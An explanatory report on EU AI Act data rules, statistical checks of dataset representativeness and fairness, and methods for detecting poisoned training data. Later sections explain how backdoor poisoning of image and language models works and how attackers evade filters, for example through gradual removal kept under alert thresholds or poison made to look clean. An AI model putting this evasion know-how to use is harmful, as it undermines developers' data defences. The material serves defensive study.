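The amendments also deleted Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Its replacement, Article 4a, extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Osborne Clarke's copy marks deletions by colour, so a reader of the plain text could mistake the deleted paragraph for current law.

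Sensitive data here means what EU law calls special categories, such as ethnic origin, health and religion. These do not include sex or age, so the company in the hiring example could compare invitation rates for men and women without relying on Article 4a. It would need a legal basis such as Article 4a to compare them by ethnicity or disability.

The European Union attached strict conditions:

- The organisation cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
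- It limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- It controls and documents access, and gives no other party access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

The regulation justifies Article 4a on the ground that detecting bias is a substantial public interest. It adds that deployers can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk category can do harm, for example when they score people's applications for public permits or licences.

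The hospital study supports this argument, because Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know patients' race to discover the bias in an algorithm that did not use it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gave their views on the draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026). Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* describes the wider permission as one of their central concerns. The two bodies did not reject it, and Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they acknowledged that undetected bias carries its own risks.

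They objected to how widely organisations could use the exception. EU law generally prohibits the use of such data. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the two bodies wanted strict limits to prevent abuse. As Mondaq summarises their advice, organisations should use the data only when it is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is sufficiently serious.

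The final text requires strict necessity and covers only biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. These limits meet much of the objection. But the permission now extends to a very large number of organisations, and each will initially decide for itself whether its use is necessary.

The safeguards also make monitoring harder. If a company deletes ethnicity data after correcting a bias, it may have to collect it again to check the next batch of records. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a company from relying on Article 4a to give outside researchers the kind of access that Obermeyer and colleagues had.

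Article 4a took effect in July 2026, well before the high-risk duties, so that providers can prepare for them. For everyone else it is only a permission, and it expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

### What practitioners report

*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) offers evidence of what developers do now, which official advice and a future legal duty do not. The researchers studied 25 professionals at one software company headquartered in Brazil, including ten data scientists and four testers. They interviewed 22 and had the other three answer a written questionnaire. They also followed discussions in two of the company's online chat groups and read testing documents from one project.

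They use the term "bias smells" for six warning signs that a project may be building in unfairness. Four are technical: simplified training conditions, unbalanced datasets, unsuitable performance measures and unplanned testing. The other two are developers' lack of awareness of how users differ, and teams whose members have similar backgrounds.

Practitioners knew about several of the problems described earlier. One explained that a model trained on unbalanced data could reach 90% accuracy and still get an entire class wrong. Others described using plain backgrounds or black-and-white pictures to make training easier, although real conditions would be more varied. One participant said that an engineer might label data according to personal perception.

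Teams that knew about a problem did not always have a routine for checking it. Participants said that teams often postponed or overlooked fairness testing, especially where the company had no policy on it. One participant explained that "people haven't defined a testing approach yet" because the field is still new.

The study shows that these problems occur, but not how common they are. The researchers interviewed volunteers and people the volunteers recommended, for only 17 to 35 minutes each. The interviews took place in June and July 2024, before the AI Act entered into force and almost a year before the joint guidance. Later observations of the chat groups supported the findings, but the interviews were not repeated.

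*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, December 2025), a doctoral dissertation, reports similar problems from interviews with nine AI practitioners. They described their organisations' fairness rules as fragmented, unevenly applied and often disconnected from daily work. Deadlines, budgets and performance targets competed with fairness, and several participants wanted common standards like those in the AI Act. The dissertation concludes that technical corrections alone cannot make a system fair.

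The two studies cover only 34 people, and both are about bias. De Souza Santos and colleagues asked their interviewees about historical bias, testing and shortcuts, but not about poisoning. The material that dataset maintainers publish is better evidence of how practitioners deal with tampering.

| Step | Required of high-risk systems by the AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Advised by NSA, CISA and FBI | Evidence of current practice |
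|---|---|---|---|
| State use and population | Data must suit the purpose, people and setting | Data should represent the relevant information | Some practitioners describe training on simplified conditions |
| Record provenance | Practices must cover the data's origin | Signed, append-only ledger | Olmo 3's developers document their pipeline; large AI companies rarely do |
| Hash and sign | Not mentioned in Articles 10 or 15 | Hash raw data and sign revisions | Maintainers of six of ten image collections publish hashes |
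| Check format and duplicates | Practices must cover cleaning | Check metadata and remove duplicates | Standard in published web-text pipelines |
| Compare make-up | Data must be "sufficiently representative" | Regular audits | Practitioners report unbalanced datasets |
| Audit labels | Practices must cover labelling and assumptions | No specific check of what labels stand for | One practitioner describes labels based on an engineer's perception |
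| Freeze a version | Providers keep technical documentation for ten years | Verify the database before each run | Little public evidence |
| Watch new data | Providers must address feedback loops | Monitor inputs and outputs | Little public evidence |
| Keep a route back | Providers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a faulty system | Store changes as new entries | Little public evidence |

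Companies may take these steps without publishing evidence that they do. They have good reason to keep their defences against poisoning secret, since an attacker could use a description of them to avoid detection. But without public evidence, outsiders cannot tell a well-monitored dataset from one that nobody has checked.

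## How representativeness is measured, and what the statistics miss

Whether a dataset counts as representative depends on which reference population someone chooses. For example, a lender's training file might contain 30% women, when women make up 30% of its past applicants, 40% of the people who meet its income rules and 50% of the adults in its region. The file matches the past applicants exactly, but its share of women is only three quarters of the share among people who meet the income rules and three fifths of the share among adults in the region.

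### Choosing the reference population

The right comparison group depends on the lender's purpose. Past applicants are the easiest to count and a sensible reference if the lender only wants accurate predictions for the kind of people who already apply. But if women stopped applying because the lender used to turn them down, the file could match past applicants perfectly and still have too few women compared with everyone eligible. The broadest comparison group is everyone the model could affect, including people who would apply if the lender changed its rules.

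Sometimes no suitable population figures exist. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative if the population's distribution is unknown. A lender can use census figures for the adults in its region, but no equivalent figures exist for the questions people will ask a chatbot.

The word "representative" is also ambiguous. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish a sample that is a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, from one that covers the population, with examples of every relevant kind of person in any proportion. They reviewed 140 papers that introduced datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. Coverage appeared in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other, compared with 14% and 31% for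 the miniature. A few papers called their data representative without giving a reason.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard then tested the two ideas on census records from 195,665 Californians, training models to predict income from samples of about 31,000 people. The model trained on a miniature had a lower overall error than the one trained on a sample that favoured unusual people, but the second model did better on two measures of fairness between white people, who made up 62.2% of the data, and Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. A miniature of that size contains only about 280 Native Americans, so a developer may have to depart from the population's proportions to serve its smallest groups well.

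### Three measures of the same dataset

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records. A group makes up 12% of the population the hospital serves but 6% of the records, so it has 600 records instead of the 1,200 that would match its share of the population.

The representation ratio is a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the reference population, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares match. A group that makes up 6% of the dataset and 12% of the population has a ratio of 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5.

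The chi-square test compares the number of records in each category with the number expected in a random sample from the population:

χ² = sum of (actual count − expected count)² / expected count

For the hospital, this is (600 − 1,200)² / 1,200 + (9,400 − 8,800)² / 8,800, or about 341. With two categories, only 5% of random samples would give a value above 3.84, so chance does not plausibly explain the missing patients.

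The population stability index (PSI) uses shares instead of counts:

PSI = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

The small group contributes (0.06 − 0.12) × ln(0.5), or 0.042, and everyone else contributes 0.004, for a total of about 0.046.

Banks use PSI to check whether their current borrowers still resemble the ones whose records they used to build a credit model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its customary alert levels to a 1994 book on credit scoring. Banks take no action if the value is below 0.1, investigate if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may rebuild the model if it is higher. Under these thresholds, nobody would investigate the hospital's file, even though half of the group's expected records are missing.

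### Why the measures disagree

The representation ratio measures a group's shortfall relative to its own size. PSI measures the shift in the whole population. It weights each group's term by the change in that group's share, so a small group can lose half its members without adding much to the total. The chi-square test measures how unlikely the mismatch would be by chance, and its result depends heavily on the number of records.

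| Group's share of the population | Group's share of the data | Records | Ratio | Chi-square | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 10,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.275 |
| 12% | 6% | 10,000 | 0.5 | 341 | 0.046 |
| 12% | 6% | 100 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.046 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.003 |
| 12% | 11.9% | 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 9.5 | 0.00001 |

In the first four rows, the group has half the records it should have, but PSI ranges from almost zero to 0.275, which is high enough to consider rebuilding the model. The chi-square test doesn't detect the shortfall among 100 records, where it could be due to chance, but detects a difference of a tenth of a percentage point among a million records.

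The hospital's group would have to fall to about 3.8% of the records, less than a third of its proper share, before PSI reached 0.1. If the group were missing entirely, the formula would require the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Potgieter and colleagues' version avoids this by skipping empty categories, but it would then score the file at only 0.015, lower than when half the group was present.

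Fixed alert levels are also unreliable in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten categories from a population that had not changed. PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the samples, which would have led the bank to rebuild a sound model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that a statistically sound alert level would fall as the sample grows and rise with the number of categories.

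*Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses American cancer records to compare patients in 2000 with patients in 2015 to 2020. Most of the chi-square tests were significant even though the differences were small. Lu, Song and colleagues conclude that PSI picks out the changes that matter in large datasets, but their PSI of 2.96 for the change in patients' ages between 2000 and 2016 is a hundred times too large. They entered percentages, such as 13.61, where the formula needs shares, such as 0.1361.

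The correct figure is about 0.03. Their highest score was 2.96, so none of their comparisons reaches 0.1 if they calculated the others in the same way. PSI would not have triggered an alert over these 16 years, even though the share of patients aged 65 to 69 rose from 13.6% to 16.5% and the share aged 75 to 79 fell from 13.6% to 10.5%.

Potgieter and colleagues propose a modified chi-square test in which the analyst decides beforehand how large a shift in any category is tolerable. In one of their examples, a bank expected 500 borrowers in each of 20 risk categories, but two had shrunk to 150 and 170. PSI was 0.106, barely above the first alert level, while the modified test put the shift in its most serious class. But their recommended formula for the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, so in a very large dataset the test would again flag trivial differences. An analyst could avoid that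 by fixing the tolerance at, say, one percentage point.

The representation ratio is the most useful of the three measures for monitoring a small group, as long as the number of records behind it is also reported.

### The cost of small groups

A group can have the right share of a dataset and still have too few records for anyone to check how well the model serves it. If a model is wrong about a proportion *p* of a group and the hospital tests it on *n* members, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

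1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points for the 600 records and 0.6 for the other 9,400. The hospital could easily overlook that a model was wrong for 12% of the smaller group and 10% of everyone else. These margins also assume that the hospital can test the model on every record. If it holds back 30% of the records for testing, the smaller group has only 180 test records and its margin grows to 4.4 points.

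Halving the margin takes four times as many records, so bringing the group up to its proper 1,200 would reduce it only from 2.4 points to 1.7.

Combining attributes leaves far fewer records in each subgroup. Six yes-or-no attributes, such as sex, disability and whether someone lives in a rural area, divide the patients into 64 subgroups with an average of 156 records each, and a subgroup of that size has a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Many subgroups would be far smaller than the average. If each attribute applied to 12% of patients, independently of the others, the expected number of patients with all six would be 0.03. Testing so many subgroups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, about three of the 64 would appear to differ even if the model treated everyone alike.

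Medical researchers can estimate these effects before collecting any data. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* uses records of 20,413 intensive-care patients in Boston, 508 of them Asian, to plan a model that predicts kidney injury. A standard calculation gives a minimum of 511 patients, about 13 of whom would be Asian in a random sample. Including ethnicity as a predictor raises the minimum to 795, and at that size the model's risk estimates are about twice as uncertain for Asian patients as for white patients.

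When the model left ethnicity out, its estimates were about equally precise for both groups, because it learned the effect of age or blood pressure from all the patients. This agrees with the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, in which removing most of a group often did little harm. But if age or blood pressure affects the risk differently in Asian patients, their estimates could be precise and still wrong, and 13 people are too few to show the error.

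The same paper shows how much a rare group can increase the number of patients needed. For a model of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, the standard minimum was 453 patients. Keeping the uncertainty interval within 10 percentage points for every patient would take 9,126, mainly because of one uncommon combination of symptoms.

### When nobody recorded group membership

All these measures require knowing each person's group, and many organisations don't have that information. In *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues describe how a team at Facebook checked its systems. They write that internet platforms may ask for age and gender but rarely collect or infer race, religion or sexual orientation, and that for some groups they had no data to check fairness. In the EU, Article 4a now lets organisations process such data to correct bias, under strict conditions, but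 people can still decline to provide it.

Even a modest number of missing answers can make a comparison unreliable. Suppose 600 of the hospital's 10,000 patients say they belong to the group and another 1,000 don't answer. The group's true share could be anywhere from 6% to 16%, so it might be under-represented or over-represented. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that when demographic labels are missing, an audit may be unable to establish whether a correction reduced the gap it targeted. It adds that overall figures can hide the fact that a gain in fairness came from making the model worse for everyone.

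One common response is to guess each person's group from other information, such as name and address. Bakalar and colleagues expect such guesses to increase errors in group membership "by orders of magnitude" compared with people's own answers. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of group A and 10% of group B. If 30% of the people labelled A really belong to B, and 5% of those labelled B really belong to A, the measured error rates are 17% and 10.5%, so the gap appears to be 6.5 percentage points instead of 10.

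This example assumes that the guesses go wrong at random, but often they don't. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) linked insurance data to voter records in North Carolina and found that the errors varied with the racial make-up and wealth of the area. People who live where most residents belong to another group are easier to misclassify, and they may also differ from other members of their own group in income or health. The measured gap then mixes the effects of race and place, so an auditor can't assume that it simply understates the true gap.

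A substitute for a person's demographic group is sometimes more informative than the group itself. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of software that detects abusive language, whose performance may depend more directly on a writer's dialect than on the writer's race. A legal audit might still need data on race.

Another approach is to calculate the largest and smallest gaps that the available data allows. Suppose a bank approves 95% of applicants in one occupation, and the census shows that 20% of people in that occupation belong to an ethnic minority. If the applicants resemble the people in the census, there are two extremes:

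- If every rejected applicant belonged to the minority, the bank approved 75% of the minority and 100% of the majority.
- If none did, it approved 100% of the minority and about 94% of the majority.

The true gap must therefore lie between 25 points against the minority and 6 points in its favour. If the bank approved only 60% of applicants, the range would run from 75 points against the minority to 50 points in its favour, which is too wide to be useful.

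Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, extend this idea to a case where a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupation, and a census records occupation and ethnicity. They treat each attribute as having two values, so there are eight possible combinations. The two datasets limit how common each combination can be but leave two numbers undetermined. They try up to 10,000 pairs of values for these numbers, calculate the gap in approval rates for each pair, and report the lowest and highest gaps.

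In 25,000 simulated cases, the true gap always fell inside the range. But the range was 57 points wide on average, which is often too wide to show which group the model favours. The average of all the candidate values was close to the truth across the simulations as a whole, but it was typically off by about 15 points in a single case, so it is a poor basis for judging any particular bank.

Some ranges are still informative. In a test on real income data, every possible value for the ratio of women's to men's rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8, the level below which American regulators may suspect discrimination. An auditor could therefore have raised a warning without knowing anyone's sex. However, the calculations used only three yes-or-no attributes, and the computing required grows exponentially as attributes are added.

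### Gradual drift and sudden attacks

The statistics that compare a dataset with a population can also compare this month's data with last month's. Joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their foreign partners says that gradual change is more likely to be data drift, while "abrupt and dramatic" change is more likely to be an attack. Its stated reason is that attackers often want a quick and large effect, but it cites no evidence for the rule.

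Some of the guidance's examples of drift are abrupt. A switch from miles to kilometres immediately makes every distance value in the file 61% larger. Without any attack, American cancer registries recorded 10% fewer cases in 2020 than in 2019, probably because the pandemic interrupted screening.

Even if every attack were abrupt, most abrupt changes could still have innocent causes. Suppose a company's data changes abruptly 20 times a year for reasons such as software updates and new suppliers, and an attacker strikes once in ten years. Only about one abrupt change in 200 would be an attack.

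The other half of the rule is more dangerous, because it gives an attacker a way to avoid suspicion. Suppose someone with access to the hospital's file removes members of the 12% group so that their share falls by half a percentage point each month. After a year it is 6%. If a monitor compares each month with the one before, PSI never exceeds 0.0005, whereas a comparison with the original file gives 0.046. This is a good reason to keep a fixed version of the data and measure against it. Even then, PSI stays below the customary alert level, so the analyst would need to look at the ratio.

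The rule works best for crude attacks that flood a system with bad data, like the abuse that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from within a day. It does not help against a backdoor, which may produce no visible change.

Provenance records are a better way to tell the causes apart. They would show that the distances changed on the day a supplier updated its software, or that a newly added patient had never been seen at any clinic. An abrupt change is worth investigating whatever caused it, because a model trained on miles will make bad predictions from kilometres.

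### Poison in a dataset with the right proportions

A few hundred poisoned documents are far too few to noticeably change any of these measures in a large dataset. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, and 12% are about health, which is exactly the intended share. An attacker then adds 250 poisoned documents, all about health. That number was enough to create a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The health share rises from 12% to 12.0002%. The representation ratio is 1.00002, chi-square is about 0.005 and PSI is less than one ten-billionth.

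Chance alone would change the number of health documents by much more, typically by about 3,250 in random samples of 100 million. The attacker would have to add roughly 7,200 documents for a chi-square test to show a significant difference at the 5% level.

Counting narrower categories would make the test more sensitive. If the developer counted documents about one obscure medicine and expected 1,000, an extra 250 would give a chi-square of about 62. But the developer doesn't know which subject an attacker will choose. Testing 100,000 narrow subjects at the 5% level would produce about 5,000 false alarms, and a stricter level would let smaller attacks through. An attacker could also spread the poison across many subjects, since a backdoor depends on the trigger rather than the topic.

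### Unfair labels in a dataset with the right proportions

Unfair labels can far outnumber poisoned documents without changing any measure of a dataset's make-up. Suppose the hospital corrects its file so that the group has exactly 1,200 of the 10,000 records. The ratio is now 1, and chi-square and PSI are both 0. Suppose also that 30% of patients in every group need extra care, but doctors recorded the need for only 15% of this group. The file then contains 180 wrong labels, but all three measures would be the same if every label were correct.

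Applying the measures to the labels helps only if the analyst has a fair reference to compare them with. A comparison with last year's labels would show no change if doctors overlooked the same proportion of patients in both years. Lu and colleagues similarly acknowledge that PSI cannot detect a selection bias that affects both samples. The Data Bias Profile might miss such a bias too. As in the hiring file, comparing the groups with each other would show a gap but not its cause.

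Bakalar and colleagues could check Facebook's labels against better ones. Facebook employed people to mark posts that broke its rules on bullying, and experts on the rules reviewed a subset of the same posts. Comparing the labellers' raw error rates between groups would have been misleading, because most posts are easy to label. If a group posts many birthday greetings, the labellers' error rate for that group will be lower, even if they are no fairer to it.

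The team therefore used signal detection theory, a model of human judgement from psychology. It assumes that labellers mark a post as bullying when the evidence they see in it passes some threshold. Let *f* be the share of harmless posts that labellers wrongly mark, *m* the share of bullying posts that they miss, and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

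- the labellers' threshold is *t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − *f*);
- their ability to tell bullying from harmless posts is *d′* = *t* − Φ⁻¹(*m*).

Suppose labellers wrongly mark 10% of group A's harmless posts as bullying and miss 10% of its bullying posts. For group B, they wrongly mark 16% and miss 6%. Their ability to tell bullying from harmless posts is almost the same for both groups, at 2.56 for A and 2.55 for B, but their threshold for marking a post as bullying is 1.28 for A and 0.99 for B. They need less evidence to mark a post from group B, which is a bias against its members if bullying is equally common in both groups. If it isn't, the full method adjusts for the difference.

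The calculation depends on the experts being right. If they share the labellers' prejudice against group B, their judgements will match the biased labels and the thresholds will look equal.

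## Tests of methods for finding poisoned data

Counting records by group or topic cannot reveal a few hundred poisoned documents, so researchers have built detectors that score each example separately. Each detector relies on an assumption about how poisoned data differs from clean data. Researchers test a detector on data they have poisoned themselves, so they know which examples are poisoned and can measure its detection and false alarm rates.

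### Outlier removal

The simplest detectors remove examples that lie far from others with the same label. A developer turns each example into a list of numbers, averages the lists for each label to find that label's centre, and discards anything beyond a chosen distance. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) writes the rule as keeping an example *x* with label *y* only if

‖*x* − μ<sub>*y*</sub>‖ ≤ *r*<sub>*y*</sub>

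where μ<sub>*y*</sub> is the centre and *r*<sub>*y*</sub> the cut-off distance.

A developer without trusted clean data has to calculate the centre from the suspect file, so poisoned examples can pull it towards themselves. The rule also assumes that poison lies far from the clean data, and it fails when that isn't true. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), several more elaborate detectors make the same assumption, and attackers can violate it by designing poison that lies close to clean examples.

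For text, a filter can use perplexity instead of distance and discard the documents to which a language model assigns the lowest probability. This should catch gibberish, but other poison can be more predictable than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on fine-tuning data for three tasks, and the poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones in all three. With the false alarm rate capped at 5%, the filter found 2.8% of the poison in a set of exam-style questions, while flagging 5% of the examples at random would have found about 5%.

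The same study ranked examples by the model's error on them after some training, on the theory that poisoned examples are harder to learn. But in two of the three tasks, practically every poisoned example had a lower error than every clean one. A developer who knew this could remove the examples with the lowest error instead, but nobody can tell which end of the ranking to remove without known poisoned examples to test on.

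### Activation clustering

A backdoor may be easier to see inside a trained model than in the data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a road-sign classifier. The poisoned images show stop signs with a sticker, labelled as speed limits. The trained model gives these images the same label as genuine speed-limit signs, but it does so in response to the stop sign and the sticker. Its activations, the values its internal units take while it processes an image, should therefore differ between the two kinds of image.

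The method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the model and record the activations in its last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort these records by label and compress each one to a few numbers.
4. Divide the records for each label into two clusters of similar examples.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because the clustering procedure always produces two clusters, even from clean data. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the examples under a clean label tended to split roughly in half, whereas poisoned examples formed a smaller cluster. Poisoned and genuine examples were separated more than 99% of the time. A developer can therefore flag any cluster below a certain size. More slowly but more directly, the developer can train a new model without the suspect cluster and see how it labels those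 images. If it labels most of them as stop signs, the speed-limit labels were probably false.

Activation clustering relies on poisoned examples forming a small, compact group within their label. A group of clean examples, such as speed-limit signs photographed at night, could in principle look the same, although Chen and colleagues found that the method still worked on labels containing several natural subgroups. It works less well when the trigger is faint. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images did not separate well when the trigger was a single pixel.

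### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from a model trained on the suspect data, but they look for a direction instead of a cluster. Let *R*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) be the model's internal representation of example *i*, a long list of numbers. For each label, the developer does the following:

1. Calculate the average representation, *R̄*, and subtract it from every example's representation, so that the data is centred on zero.
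2. Find the direction *v* along which the centred representations vary most.
3. Give each example the score τ<sub>*i*</sub> = ((*R*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *R̄*) · *v*)², the square of its position along that direction.
4. Remove the highest scorers, taking 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the label might contain.

The developer then retrains the model from scratch on what is left.

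The method assumes that poison shifts the average. If the poisoned examples all sit to one side of the clean ones, the gap between the two groups adds variation in that direction, so *v* points roughly from one group to the other. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups if the distance between their averages is at least

σ√(6/ε)

where ε is the poisoned share and σ limits how widely either group spreads in any direction. At a poisoned share of 5%, the required distance is about 11σ, and at 0.1% it is about 77σ. The researchers chose the constant 6 somewhat arbitrarily, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. The rarer the poison, the further it must lie from the clean data before the proof applies.

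The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned images, the model misclassified about 90% of test pictures that carried the trigger. The method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. After retraining, the error on pictures with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean model's. The same calculation didn't work on raw pixels. Training makes the trigger stand out in the model's internal representation because it is so useful for predicting the label.

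Even if the method removes every poisoned image in this test, it discards far more clean images than poisoned ones. The developer doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the method removes 375 images from each of the ten labels. At most 250 of those 3,750 images are poisoned.

An attacker can also design images that don't shift the average much. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) planted 100 poisoned images that closely resembled the clean images with the same label. The spectral method was run on images with that label and could flag 135 of them, but it found none of the poisoned images in most tests and about half in its best test.

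### Detectors for fine-tuning data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both require a full training run before cleaning can start, which is practical for a small image classifier but not for pretraining a large language model. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training run by scoring fine-tuning examples with the developer's existing pretrained model.

For each example, they calculate the gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. They break part of the gradient into its 16 strongest directions and measure how evenly its strength is spread among them. If *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is direction *j*'s share of the total strength, the score is

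*H* = −(sum of *p*<sub>*j*</sub> log *p*<sub>*j*</sub>) / log 16

A score near 0 means one direction dominates, and a score of 1 means all 16 are equally strong. The researchers expect poisoned examples to score high because they have to teach the model both the ordinary task and a response to the trigger.

The method found every poisoned example in 16 tests, which covered four question-and-answer datasets and four kinds of backdoor, and none of the backdoors worked after filtering. The conditions were favourable, since poison made up 10% of the data by default and every poisoned answer ended with the same advertisement for a malicious link.

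The method also flagged clean examples, which lowers its F1 score. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that finds no poison. On one of the four datasets, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of about 0.7. With a detection rate of 100% and 10% of the data poisoned, this implies a precision of roughly 56% and a false alarm rate of about 9%. If only 0.1% of the data had been poisoned, the same false alarm rate would have meant about 90 clean examples flagged for each poisoned one.

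Detectors do much worse when the poison looks like ordinary data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics questions and answers. They ran three detectors of unusual text on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together, and had a language model review each pair. Five of these ten tests found none of the poisoned examples.

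A detector that examined only the answers did best, finding 38.8% of the poison with a precision of 36.9%, for an F1 of 0.378. The researchers set the three text detectors to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the true share of poison. A developer screening real contributions wouldn't know that share.

### Review by a language model

Having a language model read each example relies on poison looking wrong to a careful reader. In the test by Furukawa and Oprea, the model judged whether each example suited the task, answered the question and respected safety and privacy. It found 4.1% of the poison, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Since poison made up about 2% of the data, flagging examples at random would have done as well.

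Language models are also unreliable at finding plain errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* gave six models the same rules that human reviewers had used to mark faults in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The humans agreed with one another at 0.92 on a similar scale.

Lightweight classifiers that score pages for quality can rate poisoned text above genuine pages. DCLM's classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's prose as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl. The prose was also more predictable than genuine web text, with a median perplexity of 31 against 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that selects for low perplexity would have favoured it too.

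Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that filters that removed every example of a crude trigger caught at most 5.8% of a subtler poison, even when the researchers specified what the filters should look for.

### TraceGuard

The strongest recent results for filtering come from *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for collections of captioned images. The method starts from what poisoned examples must do to a model rather than how they look. A small number of examples can redirect a model only if they all push it the same way, so they probably share a feature, such as a repeated phrase or a mismatch between one kind of picture and its text.

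TraceGuard uses existing image and text models to give every picture and caption a position, with similar items close together. It then makes six measurements of each example. One of them finds the ten most similar pictures and checks whether their captions resemble this picture's caption:

*S*(*i*) = (1/10) × sum of the similarities between caption *i* and the captions of its ten neighbours

A low value means that the caption doesn't fit the picture's neighbours. Other measurements include how often a phrase recurs across the collection and whether deleting it makes a caption fit better with its neighbours.

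The tool ranks all the examples on these measurements and flags those near the top of several rankings. It then adjusts the flagged set, for example by adding lower-ranked examples that share an unusual phrase with those already in it. It also uses the rankings to calculate how many examples to remove, so the developer doesn't have to guess how many are poisoned.

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next-best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. After training on the filtered data, the attack's success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations, although in one of these the attack had hardly worked before filtering. The table gives some of the successes and the two clearest failures.

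| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success without filtering | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 100% | 0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| MP-Nav | 100% | 4.5% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| BadCLIP++ | 100% | 4.7% | 91.4% | 3.2% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 10.0% | 100% | 0% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 91.3% | 4.1% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| CBV | 90.0% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

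When the researchers removed the same number of examples at random, the BadCLIP++ attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time, so it mattered which examples were removed, not just how many.

ToxicTextCLIP shows that a high detection rate does not guarantee protection. TraceGuard removed nine tenths of the poison, but the attack worked as well as before. In a separate test, the researchers deleted only the poison that TraceGuard had detected, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Deleting all the poison lowered the success rate to 1.6%. In the GradSentry tests, by contrast, a rival method missed about a tenth of the poison in one dataset, yet the backdoors no longer worked. Protection depends on whether the remaining poison is enough for the attack to work, which varies between attacks.

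TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tested. Poison as rare as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments is therefore far below the rates at which TraceGuard has worked. TraceGuard also needs images, so it can't be used on text alone.

An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can also evade it, but doing so sometimes weakens the attack. Adapting both images and wording cut the detection rate for BadCLIP++ to 1%, but the altered attack succeeded only 8% of the time even with no filter, down from 87%. Another attack remained more effective after its wording was varied. TraceGuard found only 12.7% of the poison, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

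### Subliminal learning

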